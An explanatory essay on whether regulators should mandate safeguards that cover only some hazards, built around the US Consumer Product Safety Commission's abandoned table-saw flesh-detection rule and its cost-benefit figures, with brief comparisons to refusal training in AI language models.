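# Should regulators mandate AI safeguards that cover only some hazards?

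## What is a partial safeguard, and in what ways can a regulator require one?

A partial safeguard reduces the harm from some of a product's hazards and leaves the others untouched. Most safety devices are partial. A regulator who wants one in every product has to decide what form the requirement should take and how much credit a firm should get for meeting it.

A table saw is a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the operator pushes a board into it by hand. Since 2004, Americans have been able to buy saws that react to skin. In the design sold by the company SawStop, the blade carries a small electrical signal, a finger touching the blade changes the signal, and a brake stops the blade within milliseconds. The operator gets a shallow cut instead of a possible amputation. Engineers call this active injury mitigation, or AIM. It acts only when the blade touches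 the body, so it doesn't prevent injuries from other causes. In Occupational Health & Safety's *New Study Finds Table Saw Injuries Remain Consistently High* (2010), thrown debris accounted for 10% of the injuries with a recorded mechanism, and lifting or moving the saw for another 6%.

A large language model is an AI system that produces text, and increasingly carries out tasks, in response to requests. Developers train these models to refuse requests they judge harmful, such as a request for the steps to make a nerve agent. This training helps only when a request is dangerous and the model identifies it as dangerous, so it does not prevent harm when a system handles an innocent request badly. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes such a case, in which Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm that favoured men because most of the past applicants in its training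 data were men.

### How much harm a safeguard removes

The spinning blade is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm, and so is a model that can help someone make a weapon. A failure mode is one particular way in which a hazard turns into harm: a hand meets the blade, or a board flies back at the operator. Add up the expected harm from every failure mode (how likely each is, times how bad) and the sum is the total risk. Coverage is the share of that total that comes from the failure modes a safeguard addresses. Effectiveness is the fraction of that share it removes, and residual risk is whatever remains:

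residual risk = total risk × (1 − coverage × effectiveness)

Suppose a machine causes $1,000 of expected harm over its working life, $400 of it through one failure mode. A safeguard that is 90% effective against that failure mode prevents $360 of harm, so a device labeled "90% effective" leaves $640, or 64% of the total. Perfecting the device would prevent only another $40, while a second safeguard that is 50% effective against the other failure modes would prevent $300.

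Now suppose the first safeguard costs $100. Requiring it is worthwhile because it avoids $360 of harm. People who object that it leaves most of the risk in place are right, but at that price this is a bad argument against requiring it. A regulator who treats the 90% as a measure of the machine's overall safety, and so stops worrying about the machine, makes a worse mistake.

A saw brake does much better than the invented device because its coverage is high. In *Survey of Injuries Involving Stationary Saws*, Chowdhury and Paul (2011) followed up people treated in American emergency departments in 2007 and 2008, and estimated that blade contact caused 88.0% of operators' injuries, about 66,900 of 76,100. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposed rule that the agency withdrew in 2025, assumed that AIM would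 remove 90% of the cost to society of blade-contact injuries. Together, these figures suggest that about 21% of the harm would remain (1 − 0.88 × 0.90). This is only a rough guide, because the 88% is a share of injuries, counting a nicked thumb the same as a lost one, while coverage is a share of harm.

Coverage also depends on how one describes the accident. Kickback is the sudden throwing of the board back towards the operator, and estimates of how often it plays a part in injuries vary widely. Occupational Health & Safety gave 72% of injuries with a recorded mechanism, Chowdhury and Paul found that the board kicked back or jumped in 40.5% of operators' injuries, and the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, told the Consumer Product Safety Commission that the figure was 17% of the accidents reported to its members. Depending on the estimate, a riving knife, a curved plate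 behind the blade that makes kickback less likely, could cover about a sixth of accidents or nearly three quarters. Several woodworkers objected to the Commission, correctly, that SawStop's brake does not prevent kickback. But Chowdhury and Paul found that in 65.2% of the injuries caused by kickback, it had pulled the operator's hand into the saw, and the brake would act in those cases. The brake covers such an accident if the failure mode is described as "the hand meets the blade", but not if it is described as "the board kicks back". The first description is the useful one for working out what a brake achieves.

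The formula also assumes that everyone's behaviour stays the same. Commenters warned the Consumer Product Safety Commission that owners of braked saws would grow careless, and that higher prices would push people towards other, more dangerous tools. The Commission replied that it could not predict whether users would take less care, and that the benefits of its rule would still exceed the costs if AIM were only 70% effective. The difficulty is probably greater with AI models, because people intent on misuse deliberately look for failure modes that nobody has covered.

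### Four ways to require one

The bluntest way to require a partial safeguard is a design standard, a rule that names the device or method to use. For example, the voluntary American standard for table saws, published by the safety organisation UL, calls for a blade guard mounted on either a riving knife or an overhead arm. For AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that developers must fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained further to give the kind they prefer. Such rules are easy to check and make clear what firms must do. However, they go out of date quickly and, as Schuett and colleagues warn, encourage box-ticking.

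To write a good design standard, a regulator has to know that the required device works on every product and for the people who will actually use it. The table saw guard is a discouraging precedent. UL's requirement for a new modular guard took effect in January 2010, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission found no significant trend in blade-contact injuries from then until 2021. Emergency departments treated roughly 30,000 a year throughout. Users take the guard off to see the cut better, or because some cuts are impossible with it on. A one-year study by the Commission's own staff did suggest a sevenfold higher risk on saws with the older guards. The Commission gave more weight to the long trend, and the two findings remain hard to reconcile. When a design standard is wrong, users pay for the device and still get hurt, while the manufacturer has done everything the standard required.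 A firm with a better idea may have to fit the old device anyway.

A performance standard sets the result a product must achieve in a test and lets the manufacturer choose the method. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had a legal reason to prefer this form, because its governing statute authorises it to set performance or labelling requirements. Under its 2023 proposal for table saws, a probe simulating a finger would move towards the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the blade could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into it. SawStop's brake could meet that limit, but so could other mechanisms. Bosch had built a saw that used an explosive charge to drive the blade below the table, and the Felder Group later used electromagnets to do the same.

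Here the regulator needs to know which measurable result tracks the injury. UL had put the line between a simple and a complex finger wound at 4 millimetres below the surface of the skin. The Commission's staff subtracted half a millimetre for the outer layer of skin, which the test probe lacks, to get a limit of 3.5 millimetres. Because a faster hand gets a deeper cut, the Commission conceded that a saw that passed the test might still cause a serious wound if the hand was moving at more than one metre per second. It thought such speeds rare, relying partly on an estimate by Stephen Gass, one of the SawStop petitioners who had asked for the rule. If that estimate is too low, more operators will be seriously hurt than the Commission expected, and if the limit is stricter than necessary, buyers will pay more than they need to. A standard of this kind stays useful longer than a list of approved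 devices because new mechanisms can qualify without an amendment, though the test itself stays the same until the regulator reopens it.

Coglianese and Crum think performance tests can work for AI with a narrow task. A car's AI-assisted brakes, for example, can undergo the same test as any other brakes. A general-purpose model has no single task to test. A regulator could require it to decline, say, 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests, but would have to know that the list resembles what real attackers will type next year. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train their models on the list.

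Coglianese and Crum therefore prefer a management-based rule, which requires a firm to assess its own risks, choose measures and show that they are adequate. The regulator does not need to know the right safeguard in advance. A rule of this kind for saws would require each manufacturer to study how its machines injure people and justify its choice of remedy. One firm might choose a brake, and another a guard that people will leave on. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, contained duties of this type. Schuett and colleagues include among them the requirement that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk evaluate their models, assess and mitigate those risks, and report serious incidents.

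For partial safeguards, an important advantage of a duty to assess risk is that it can cover every failure mode. Design and performance standards usually address only one, so a firm can comply fully and never examine the rest. The duty also remains useful as the product changes, provided firms redo the assessment and someone competent reads it. Those conditions are hard to meet. Schuett and colleagues favour starting from broad principles under close oversight, and their stated assumptions include that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Both assumptions seem right, and together they mean that a regulator must catch firms understating their risks while knowing less than the firms do. If the regulator fails, the public suffers the harm even though the firm has filed a well-written risk assessment.

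Liability leaves the choice of safeguard to the firm and makes it pay after someone is hurt. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the standard economic account. Let a firm spend x on care, let p(x) be the probability of an accident at that level of care, and let h be the harm. The best outcome for society is the x that minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the firm pays h every time its product causes the accident, so its own expected cost is also x + p(x)h and it picks the same x. In principle this covers every failure mode without a regulator having to list any. Under negligence, the more common rule, the firm pays only if its care fell below what the court considers due, so the court has to know how much care was right. A woodworker who loses a finger would argue that a careful saw manufacturer would have fitted a brake, and the victims of a poisoning might argue that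 a careful developer would have trained its model to refuse the poisoner. Shavell adds that negligence gives firms too little reason to do things that courts find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research and development. Better safeguards come from research, so this weakness affects how quickly they improve.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what the system costs to run. In Shavell's (1983) model, from *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, neither instrument gets the level of care right. Regulation goes wrong because the regulator lacks knowledge about the risk, and liability goes wrong because some firms escape suit or cannot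 pay.

Saw injuries suit liability fairly well in two of these respects. The victim knows which machine caused the injury, and the largest manufacturers have billions of dollars in sales to set against the cost of a lost hand. A catastrophe that an AI model helped to cause could look very different. A firm with assets of A, facing a possible harm far larger than A, has reason to minimise x + p(x)A instead, and so takes too little care. Victims might also never trace the harm to the model. For injurers who often escape liability, Shavell gives the textbook remedy of scaling up the damages, so that a firm held liable one time in ten pays ten times the harm. This doesn't help if the firm couldn't pay for the harm even once. The system is also expensive to run, and Shavell cites estimates that each dollar a victim receives costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses. Liability has no technical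 specification that can become outdated, and courts can take account of new devices as they appear. But the lesson comes only after people have been injured, which is too late for some harms.

### When a requirement favours the firm that already complies

All four instruments cost firms money, and the cost alone is not evidence of favouritism. The Consumer Product Safety Commission expected its rule to raise the price of bench saws, which are small and portable, by as much as $285 to $700, and to more than double the price of the cheapest models, to $400 or more. Insofar as the increase pays for sensors, brakes and stronger frames, it is an ordinary cost of compliance, and the question is whether the avoided injuries are worth it. Some firms will find that cost harder to bear than others, but the added safety can justify this too.

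Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that a rule gives to firms already able to comply, beyond what safety requires. One way to distinguish it from compliance cost is to ask whether a rival with an equally safe product would still be unable to sell it. Bosch's table saw was nearly such a case. In tests by the Commission's staff, it cut the probe to a depth of 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres, against 1.5 to 2.8 for SawStop's, both well within the proposed limit. In January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing the saw because it infringed two SawStop patents. With no mandate in force, Bosch could still sell saws without such a system. A mandate would have left it with no table saw to sell in the United States unless it had a licence or a workable alternative of its own, even though the barred saw met the proposed limit.

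## What happened when the United States tried to require flesh detection on table saws?

The attempt lasted 22 years and produced no rule. Stephen Gass and his partners at SawStop petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in April 2003. The Commission proposed a standard in 2017, revised it in 2023 and withdrew it in September 2025. Saws with flesh detection had been on sale since 2004, and they passed the Commission's tests. The Commission had more trouble showing that the ordinary guards on new saws were inadequate.

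### How the saw detects a hand

An AIM system has to recognise a hand and then get the blade away from it. On the SawStop and Bosch saws, one circuit puts a small electrical signal on the blade and another monitors it. A human body conducts electricity and stores a little charge, so the signal changes when skin touches the blade. If the change passes a set limit, the monitoring circuit triggers the mechanism that moves the blade away. This has to happen very quickly, because if the hand is moving at one metre per second, each millisecond of delay adds roughly a millimetre to the cut.

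In SawStop's design, the trigger releases a spring that pushes an aluminium block into the teeth of the blade. The blade stops, and its momentum swings the blade assembly beneath the table while the motor loses power. The Consumer Product Safety Commission said the system usually reacts in under five milliseconds. The block and blade are then jammed together, so the owner has to remove both and fit a new brake cartridge and, if necessary, a new blade.

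Bosch's saw, the REAXX, came out in 2016. When it detects flesh, it sets off a small charge, much like a car's airbag does. The charge fires a piston that knocks the blade below the table, where it coasts to a stop. To use the saw again, the owner raises the blade and either inserts a fresh cartridge or uses the second charge in the old one.

The Felder Group's system is designed to move the blade away before a hand reaches it, so in principle the operator isn't cut at all. It surrounds the blade with an electric field and detects movement within it. Two electromagnets hold the blade's shaft in place, and when the system reverses their polarity, they repel each other and drive the blade under the table. However, the Consumer Product Safety Commission took its account of the system's performance from Felder's marketing. Felder offers the system only on its most expensive sliding saw, which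 costs more than $25,000, while about 79% of the table saws sold in America are bench saws, some of which cost less than $150. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* also mentions a system from Altendorf, another maker of sliding saws, and reports that the newer designs often use AI and image recognition to detect a nearby hand.

### The 3.5 millimetre test

The Commission's proposal would have required that a saw cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a probe moving at one metre per second, without specifying any of these mechanisms.

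On scans, the nerves and arteries lay closest to the surface at the tip of the little finger, at an average depth of 4.3 millimetres. UL therefore limited the depth of a cut to 4 millimetres, equivalent to 3.5 millimetres in a probe without an outer layer of skin. Shallower cuts generally heal with simple treatment, while deeper ones can sever nerves, tendons or blood vessels and require microsurgery. Since 4.3 millimetres is an average, some people's nerves must lie closer to the surface, and the limit protects them less.

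The Commission's staff tested the saws with a bar of conductive silicone rubber, 12.5 millimetres square and 60 millimetres long, wired to a circuit that imitated the electrical behaviour of a human body. A computer-controlled arm pushed the bar into the blade. The staff ran the test 11 times on each saw, changing the circuit to cover the range of charge that a body might store in different surroundings. Every cut on the SawStop and the Bosch stayed within the limit.

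Commenters doubted that small saws could carry such a system, so the staff also tested SawStop's 68-pound compact model, which passed. They then added aluminium framing and a SawStop brake to a 33-pound battery-powered saw and triggered the brake by remote control. The blade stopped, and the saw jumped about an inch without damage. This is good evidence that a light saw can survive the shock of braking, but the modified saw had no working detector.

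Manufacturers had reasonable complaints about the test. The proposal let each firm choose any probe that was a suitable stand-in for a person. Bosch warned that a grounded probe of solid zinc or tin would transfer charge better than a person does, so a saw might perform better in the laboratory than in a workshop. The Commission replied that the probe's material matters little compared with the circuit that imitates the body. That is true for a firm that uses the circuit, but the Commission did not propose to require its own test method.

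The choice of speed was harder to justify. SawStop had analysed 1,316 incidents and calculated that hands approached the blade at between 0.09 and 0.37 metres per second. UL considered those figures along with its own experiments on people, and judged one metre per second a reasonable first estimate for a typical accident. The Commission adopted the same number but called it a high speed, more than twice the fastest in SawStop's data. The same speed can't be both typical and unusually fast, and if UL was right, many hands would meet the blade faster than the probe did.

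The Power Tool Institute wanted tests at higher speeds as well. The staff considered these redundant because they had found that the depth of cut increases linearly with speed. The Institute had the better argument, because the staff had found this on one SawStop model and another mechanism might behave differently.

### What the device leaves uncovered

Flesh detection protects operators who touch the blade, but not those hit by flying wood. In 2015, American emergency departments treated an estimated 33,400 table saw injuries. The Consumer Product Safety Commission attributed 30,800 of them, or 92%, to blade contact. The other 2,600 included people struck by a thrown board. This split is approximate because staff counted any cut, fracture or amputation below the elbow as blade contact unless the hospital record indicated otherwise. Still, the device addresses the injuries that matter most.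 About 4,700 people who touched the blade that year lost part of a finger or hand, and table saws accounted for 18.6% of all the amputations that the Commission's hospital survey linked to consumer products.

The device also doesn't protect against all contact with the blade. Metal and wet wood conduct the signal on a SawStop or Bosch blade into the person holding the piece, so cutting them would set off the system every time. Both saws therefore have a bypass mode that switches the protection off. The bypass ends automatically once the operator turns off the saw and the blade stops, so a user who forgets about it is exposed for one session at most. But a builder who cuts wet timber all day has no protection during that work.

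The proposed rule applied only when the saw was powered on and its blade was spinning. It would not have protected someone who cut a hand while changing a stationary blade, though that is a much smaller danger. It was less clear whether the rule covered a blade still coasting after the operator had switched the saw off, which is when some people reach across to clear away an offcut.

A saw that passes the test can also cut a hand deeply if the hand is moving very fast. The Commission expected AIM to help even then, because it could turn what would have been an amputation into an injury that a surgeon could repair.

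In kickback, the blade throws a board back, which can drag a hand into the blade, perhaps at more than one metre per second. If most injuries happened this way, the test would be a poor guide to what the device achieves. The Commission was inconsistent about whether they did. For its 2017 proposal, it examined 53 accident reports and found that the board had moved unexpectedly in 20 and had not in 4, with nearly all the rest unknown. It noted that most of the cases with a known cause involved such movement. In its 2023 proposal, it concluded that most blade-contact injuries were unrelated to kickback. By then it had a staff study of injuries in 2017, in which about 57% of cases did not involve the blade pulling the victim's hand in. Victims had often been reaching for something, or had fed a hand into the blade along with the wood.

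The later conclusion is probably right. The 53 reports came from news stories, lawyers, manufacturers and members of the public, and are not a representative sample. SawStop and the Power Tool Institute were on opposite sides, but their estimates of the share of incidents involving kickback were close, at 14% and 17%. The Institute had no obvious reason to understate kickback, since its members already sold riving knives to prevent it. Chowdhury and Paul's figure of 40.5% came from 2007 and 2008, before riving knives were common. The Commission also stopped relying on their survey in 2017, after finding that people's answers about the type of saw contradicted their answers about its drive mechanism.

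SawStop provided more direct evidence on the brake, reporting over 7,000 activations without a severe injury. If that record is complete, kickback rarely defeats the brake. But the record is the company's own, and a count of activations would omit customers whose brakes failed to activate. According to the minutes in CPSC (2023), Commissioner Feldman asked staff how they had evaluated SawStop's data and about injuries associated with AIM.

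### What the Commission had to prove

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, preventing injuries was not a sufficient reason for a rule. The Commission had to consider the degree and nature of the risk, the number of products affected, the public's need for them, the effect on their cost and usefulness, and ways to limit the damage to competition and manufacturing. To issue a final rule, it then had to find that:

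- the rule was reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury
- the rule was in the public interest
- any voluntary standard already in use was unlikely to reduce the risk adequately, or too few firms were likely to follow it
- the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs
- no less burdensome requirement would reduce the risk adequately.

It also had to show that workplace safety regulation could not deal with the problem. That was fairly easy, since workplace rules depend on training and inspections, which home workshops don't have. The finding about voluntary standards was much harder to make, because virtually every new saw already came with the guard that UL's standard required.

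Manufacturers had jointly designed the "modular" guard to replace an older one that people disliked. The old guard combined a hood over the blade, a plate behind it to keep the cut open, and a set of teeth to catch a board thrown backwards. Anyone who removed the plate for a particular cut lost all three. The modular guard, which reached the market in 2007, comes off in pieces, so its plate, called a riving knife, can stay on when the hood is removed.

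Injuries did not fall after UL's standard required the new guard in 2010. Emergency departments continued to treat about 30,000 blade-contact injuries a year, with a high of 34,600 in 2020, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission found no significant trend in amputations or hospital admissions. Older saws remained in use, but their share shrank every year, so an effective guard should have steadily reduced injuries.

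The obvious explanation is that people take the guard off. In a 2015 survey of 200 owners of saws with modular guards, 80% said some cuts require removing the guard, and 59% worked without it at least sometimes. The owners were volunteers, so these percentages may not hold for everyone. CPSC's *Table Saw Update* (2019) reported that the guard was off in 88.9% of the injuries in the 2017 study. The figure was nearly the same for the old guard (91 of 102 cases) and the new one (22 of 25).

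These numbers are weaker evidence against the guard than they look. If a guard works perfectly whenever it is on, every injury will happen with it off. Judging the new guard requires comparing how often people are injured on saws that come with it and on saws that don't.

The 2017 study attempted that comparison and found the sevenfold difference, with 8.2 injuries a year for every 10,000 saws sold with the modular guard and 60.8 for every 10,000 with the old one. The Commission expected roughly the same reduction, about 85%, from AIM itself. If the guard had already achieved it, the case for a mandate would have been much weaker.

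It is hard to see how saws with the modular guard could be seven times safer than the old ones. They made up 3.9 million of an estimated 6.9 million saws in use, so if they were that much safer, total injuries should have dropped by nearly half as they replaced the old saws. The CPSC staff admitted that they could not explain the conflict, and recommended another injury study and a survey of how people use their saws.

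The flat trend is better evidence than the sevenfold figure, which depends on estimates of how many saws of each kind are in use. Staff derived those estimates indirectly from sales and expected lifetimes. The sevenfold figure also leaves out the fifth of injuries in which nobody could establish which guard the saw came with. In the trend, a rise in woodworking could mask an improvement in safety, but people would have had to use their saws almost twice as much to mask one this large.

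The Commission also argued in 2023 that even if the sevenfold figure were correct, tens of thousands of people were still getting hurt every year. This was a poor argument because most of those injuries happened on older saws. According to the study, older saws accounted for 17,800 of the 26,500 injuries in 2017, and only 3,200 definitely happened on saws with the new guard. A rule for new saws doesn't make an old saw safer until its owner replaces it, and the staff assumed that a bench saw lasts about ten years and a large cabinet saw 24. The Commission needed to show that a new saw with AIM would be much safer than a new saw with a modular guard.

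### From petition to withdrawal

According to *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, Gass first spent several years trying to license the system to saw manufacturers, without success. The petition of April 2003 argued that the technology existed and that ordinary table saws posed an unacceptable risk without it. Gass had patented the technology, and critics kept pointing out that a mandate would benefit his company.

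The Commission voted to grant the petition on 11 July 2006. Four days later it lost its quorum, the minimum number of commissioners it needs to act, and could not publish the first notice, which invites comments before the agency drafts a rule. The notice did not appear until October 2011 and drew about 1,600 comments.

UL had meanwhile begun work on its own requirement. A voluntary standard would have spared the Commission much of its legal burden, and UL's draft, which limited cuts to 4 millimetres at an approach speed of one metre per second, was very close to the eventual federal proposal. The draft failed by 14 votes to 7 in April 2015, and a second version failed by 12 to 5 a year later. The industry opposed including AIM in the standard and considered the requirements underdeveloped. Because UL needed consensus, the firms that would have had to redesign their saws were able to block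 the change.

The Commission also struggled to find out which types of saw were injuring people, which mattered because the rule might be worthwhile for one type and not for another. Contractors interviewed 275 injured people in 2014 and 2015. Two interviewers conducted 94% of the interviews, and one recorded significantly different answers to key questions than the other, so staff discarded the results.

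In 2017 the Commission voted 3–2 to publish a proposed rule anyway and ordered another injury study, covering 2016. Staff delivered it that October, but the type of saw was unknown in 62% of the completed investigations. Of the 437 comments on the proposal, about 66 supported regulation. Many woodworkers, including some who owned a SawStop, wanted to leave the choice to the buyer. The Small Business Administration's chief counsel for advocacy suggested a compromise in which a manufacturer could keep selling ordinary saws as long as it also offered one with AIM. The Commission did not adopt this compromise, which would have kept cheap saws on the market but would not have prevented most of the injuries if buyers kept choosing them.

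The Commission approved the revised proposal 3–1 in October 2023. The proposal explicitly covered battery-powered saws, which had become common since 2017, and would have given manufacturers 36 months to comply instead of the statute's usual maximum of 180 days. To prevent firms from stockpiling unprotected saws in the meantime, it would have capped each firm's production of them at 115% of the previous year's rate. The Commission estimated that the benefits would far exceed the costs.

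The Commission announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the plan and formally withdrew it on 29 September. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) also covered several unrelated proposals, including rules on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters. The Commission's only stated reason was that it no longer intended to issue final rules on them. The notice contained no finding that AIM fails, that the guard is adequate or that the costs are too high, so the withdrawal is not evidence against the device. A future Commission that wanted a rule would have to publish a new proposal.

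State legislators have tried too. California's Assembly voted 54–2 in May 2012 to require AIM on new table saws from 2015, as Claims Journal (2012) reported, but the bill never became law. In 2026 Minnesota legislators introduced similar bills in both chambers. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5281* (2026) uses the federal test of 3.5 millimetres at one metre per second and would let people sue for damages over violations. It exempts battery-powered saws and any firm that cannot get a necessary patent licence on fair terms. It would have taken effect on 1 January 2027, less than eight months after its introduction. Neither chamber appears to have voted on either bill. The last action in LegiScan's *MN SF5281* (2026) is the bill's referral to a Senate committee on 12 May, and FastDemocracy's *HF 4897* (2026) lists no action on the House bill since it went to committee on 9 April.

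## Did the benefits of the table-saw rule exceed its costs?

The rule's benefits probably exceeded its costs, though by less than the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced. In 2023 the Commission estimated the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It said it assumed that AIM would remove 90% of the harm from blade contact, but it appears to have calculated the range as if AIM would remove all of it. At 90%, the range is about $1.11 billion to $2.07 billion.

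That is still a large margin, and most objections to the estimate don't overturn it on their own. The case for the rule is weakest for cheap bench saws. Requiring AIM on them would cost more than it saves if AIM turns out to be expensive and the newer blade guard works as well as the Commission's 2017 study suggested.

### What the injuries cost

The Commission estimated that 49,176 Americans were treated for table-saw blade injuries in 2017. Emergency departments treated 26,501 of them. The Commission inferred the other 22,675, who went to a doctor's office or clinic or were admitted directly to a hospital, using a statistical model based on the age, sex and injuries of the emergency patients.

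The same model estimated the cost of each injury, counting medical treatment, lost work, and pain and suffering. The average was about $80,650 and the annual total was $3.97 billion, 69% of it for pain and suffering. Amputations were 9.1% of injuries but 55.3% of the cost. An injury treated in a doctor's office cost $24,657 on average, while one that led to hospital admission from the emergency department cost $523,761.

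The estimated cost of a table-saw injury has risen a great deal since the rulemaking began, and inflation explains only part of the increase. In 2011 CPSC estimated that there were 67,300 injuries a year, costing $2.36 billion, or about $35,000 each.

### The sum for one bench saw

Bench saws accounted for 60.9% of the injuries and $2.198 billion of the annual cost. Dividing by the 5.35 million in use gives $411 per saw per year. The Commission discounted future costs at 3% a year, because a cost counts for less the further away it is. Over a bench saw's assumed ten-year life, the present value of the injuries is:

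$411 × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $3,500

The Commission estimated injury costs of $3,503 per saw. Active injury mitigation (AIM) would prevent $3,153 of that if it were 90% effective. About one treated injury occurs for every 18 bench saws over their ten-year lives, which is a higher risk than many buyers might guess.

The rule has three costs. The largest is the extra cost of making each saw, which the Commission put at between $193 and $651. The low figure came from SawStop, which had predicted that prices would rise by no more than $150 before inflation. The high figure came from the Power Tool Institute, which had given a range of $100 to $800 in 2012. The $651 looks too high even on the Institute's numbers, because the Commission converted $800 into $1,002 in 2021 dollars, and the same conversion would turn the midpoint of the Institute's range, $450, into about $564.

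Replacement parts add $118 to the cost of a saw over its life. A new cartridge for SawStop's brake costs $95, and a new blade costs $30 to $90. Based on cartridge sales, the brake seems to fire about once every nine years.

The remaining cost falls on people who would have bought a saw at the old price and now go without. They lose consumer surplus, the difference between what a saw is worth to a buyer and its price. Spread over the bench saws still sold, this loss comes to $26 per saw if AIM is cheap and $462 if it is expensive. The total cost is therefore $338 to $1,210 per bench saw, and the net benefit is $1,943 to $2,815.

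These figures reflect the Commission's expectation that sales of all table saws would fall by 17% to 50%. Under the high cost estimate, bench saw sales would fall by 57%, from 517,000 a year to about 220,000.

### Correcting the total

The Commission multiplied the net benefit per saw by the number of saws it expected firms to sell in a year. Its "annual" benefit is therefore the lifetime value of one year's sales. It would take years for injuries to fall by that much, as new saws replaced old ones. In this last step it used the full injury cost for each saw ($3,503 for a bench saw) instead of the 90% figure it had worked out earlier. Putting the 90% figures back gives these results, with the low-cost estimate first in each pair:

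| Type of saw | Injury cost prevented per saw | Cost of the rule per saw | Saws sold per year | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | $3,153 | $338 / $1,210 | 419,083 / 219,769 | 1,179.7 / 427.0 |
| Contractor | $5,175 | $531 / $1,376 | 69,902 / 55,115 | 324.6 / 209.4 |
| Cabinet | $11,579 | $576 / $1,276 | 51,187 / 46,242 | 563.2 / 476.4 |
| All | | | 540,172 / 321,126 | 2,067.5 / 1,112.8 |

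The published range was too high by about $170 million at one end and $250 million at the other. Commissioner Trumka used the top figure as a headline in CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*.

The Commission also tested what would happen if AIM were only 70% effective, but it mislabeled the results. It reported net benefits per saw of $272.92 for bench saws, $145.98 for contractor saws and $357.45 for cabinet saws. These figures are evidently millions of dollars a year for all the saws of each type, or about $776 million in total. At 70%, AIM would prevent $2,452 of injury cost on a bench saw, leaving $1,242 after subtracting the high-end cost. Across 219,769 bench saws, that comes to $273 million, which matches the reported figure. So the Commission did scale the benefits down when it tested 70%, but seems to have forgotten to do so for its main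 estimate.

Neither slip changes the conclusion. At the high cost estimate, requiring AIM on bench saws would need to remove only 35% of the harm from blade contact to break even. For all saws together, it would need to remove only 24%.

The cabinet saw figures are more puzzling. These large workshop machines make up less than a tenth of sales but provide 43% of the corrected net benefit at the high cost, because the average cabinet-saw injury cost about $246,000. The average was $73,000 for bench saws and $46,000 for contractor saws, which are between the other two types in size and price. The Commission did not explain the difference. Bigger motors are not a good explanation, because contractor saws are more powerful than bench saws but their injuries cost the least.

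For cabinet-saw injuries to cost that much on average, more than 40% of them would have to lead to a hospital admission, judging by the Commission's average costs for each place of treatment. The share for all saws was 9.8%. The 2017 study probably included few cabinet-saw cases, so a handful of very bad injuries may have raised the average. If cabinet-saw injuries cost about as much as the average saw injury, the rule's net benefit falls to between $750 million and $1.67 billion.

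### What happens when the assumptions change

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the Commission's other figures, including its sales estimates. AIM is assumed to be 90% effective unless otherwise stated.

| Assumption | Bench saw, low cost | Bench saw, high cost | All saws per year, low cost | All saws per year, high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM 90% effective | $2,815 | $1,943 | $2.07 billion | $1.11 billion |
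| AIM 70% effective | $2,114 | $1,242 | $1.56 billion | $0.78 billion |
| AIM 50% effective | $1,414 | $542 | $1.06 billion | $0.44 billion |
| Old guard 3.5 times as risky as new | $1,170 | $300 | $0.88 billion | $0.32 billion |
| Old guard 7.19 times as risky as new | $516 | −$356 | $0.41 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Pain and suffering left out | $639 | −$233 | $0.50 billion | $0.07 billion |

The modular guard on new saws matters because the Commission measured AIM's benefit against the average saw in use in 2017, and many of those saws were old. The better the guard works, the less harm is left for AIM to prevent.

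About 57% of the saws in use had the newer guard. If the rest were 7.19 times as dangerous, as the 2017 study suggested, a saw with the new guard would carry only about 27% of the average saw's injury cost:

1 ÷ (0.57 + 0.43 × 7.19) ≈ 0.27

For a bench saw, this cuts the injury cost from $3,503 to about $950, of which AIM would prevent about $850. That is more than the low estimate of AIM's cost but less than the high one. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) staff conceded in 2019 that the net benefits would be substantially lower if the study was correct. In 2023 the CPSC said that in this case the net benefits "would not be strongly negative and could be positive", which is consistent with the rough calculation here.

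Both sides criticized the study. In Consumer Reports' *Joint comments to CPSC on staff report regarding table saw safety*, consumer groups accepted most of it but called the risk ratio its "one glaring exception". The Power Tool Institute thought the study understated the guard's benefit. The Commission noted that people who buy new saws with modern guards may be more careful than people who use old ones, in which case the guard's measured benefit would include the effect of its owners' habits.

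The Power Tool Institute's figures support the guard less strongly than its argument does. Its *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* compared accidents reported to the Institute's members before and after the guard was introduced, and found a 3.5-to-1 improvement. Even if that is right, the benefits of AIM on a bench saw would still exceed the high estimate of its cost.

The Institute also calculated that average annual table saw injuries fell by 9.3% between 2002–2006 and 2016–2021, and attributed this to the guard. If 57% of saws had the guard and people used their saws as much as before, the guard would have to prevent only about a sixth of injuries to produce that fall. AIM's benefits would then fall by less than a tenth. Given the flat national trend, the 7.19 figure is probably far too high.

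### Putting a price on pain

The Commission's model based its dollar value for pain and suffering on jury awards in product liability cases. Miller and Yarborough (2017), in *Public Interest Comment on The Consumer Product Safety Commission’s Proposed Rule*, written at George Washington University about the earlier proposal, objected that such awards go to people whom a manufacturer has wronged, whereas most table saw injuries are the user's own fault. This is a weak reason to lower the value, since losing a finger hurts just as much whoever is at fault. Their other objection was better. Most product liability cases settle out of court, 77% of them in one set of figures from the 1970s, and settlements pay less for pain than juries do, so a model built only on verdicts is likely to overstate the typical award.

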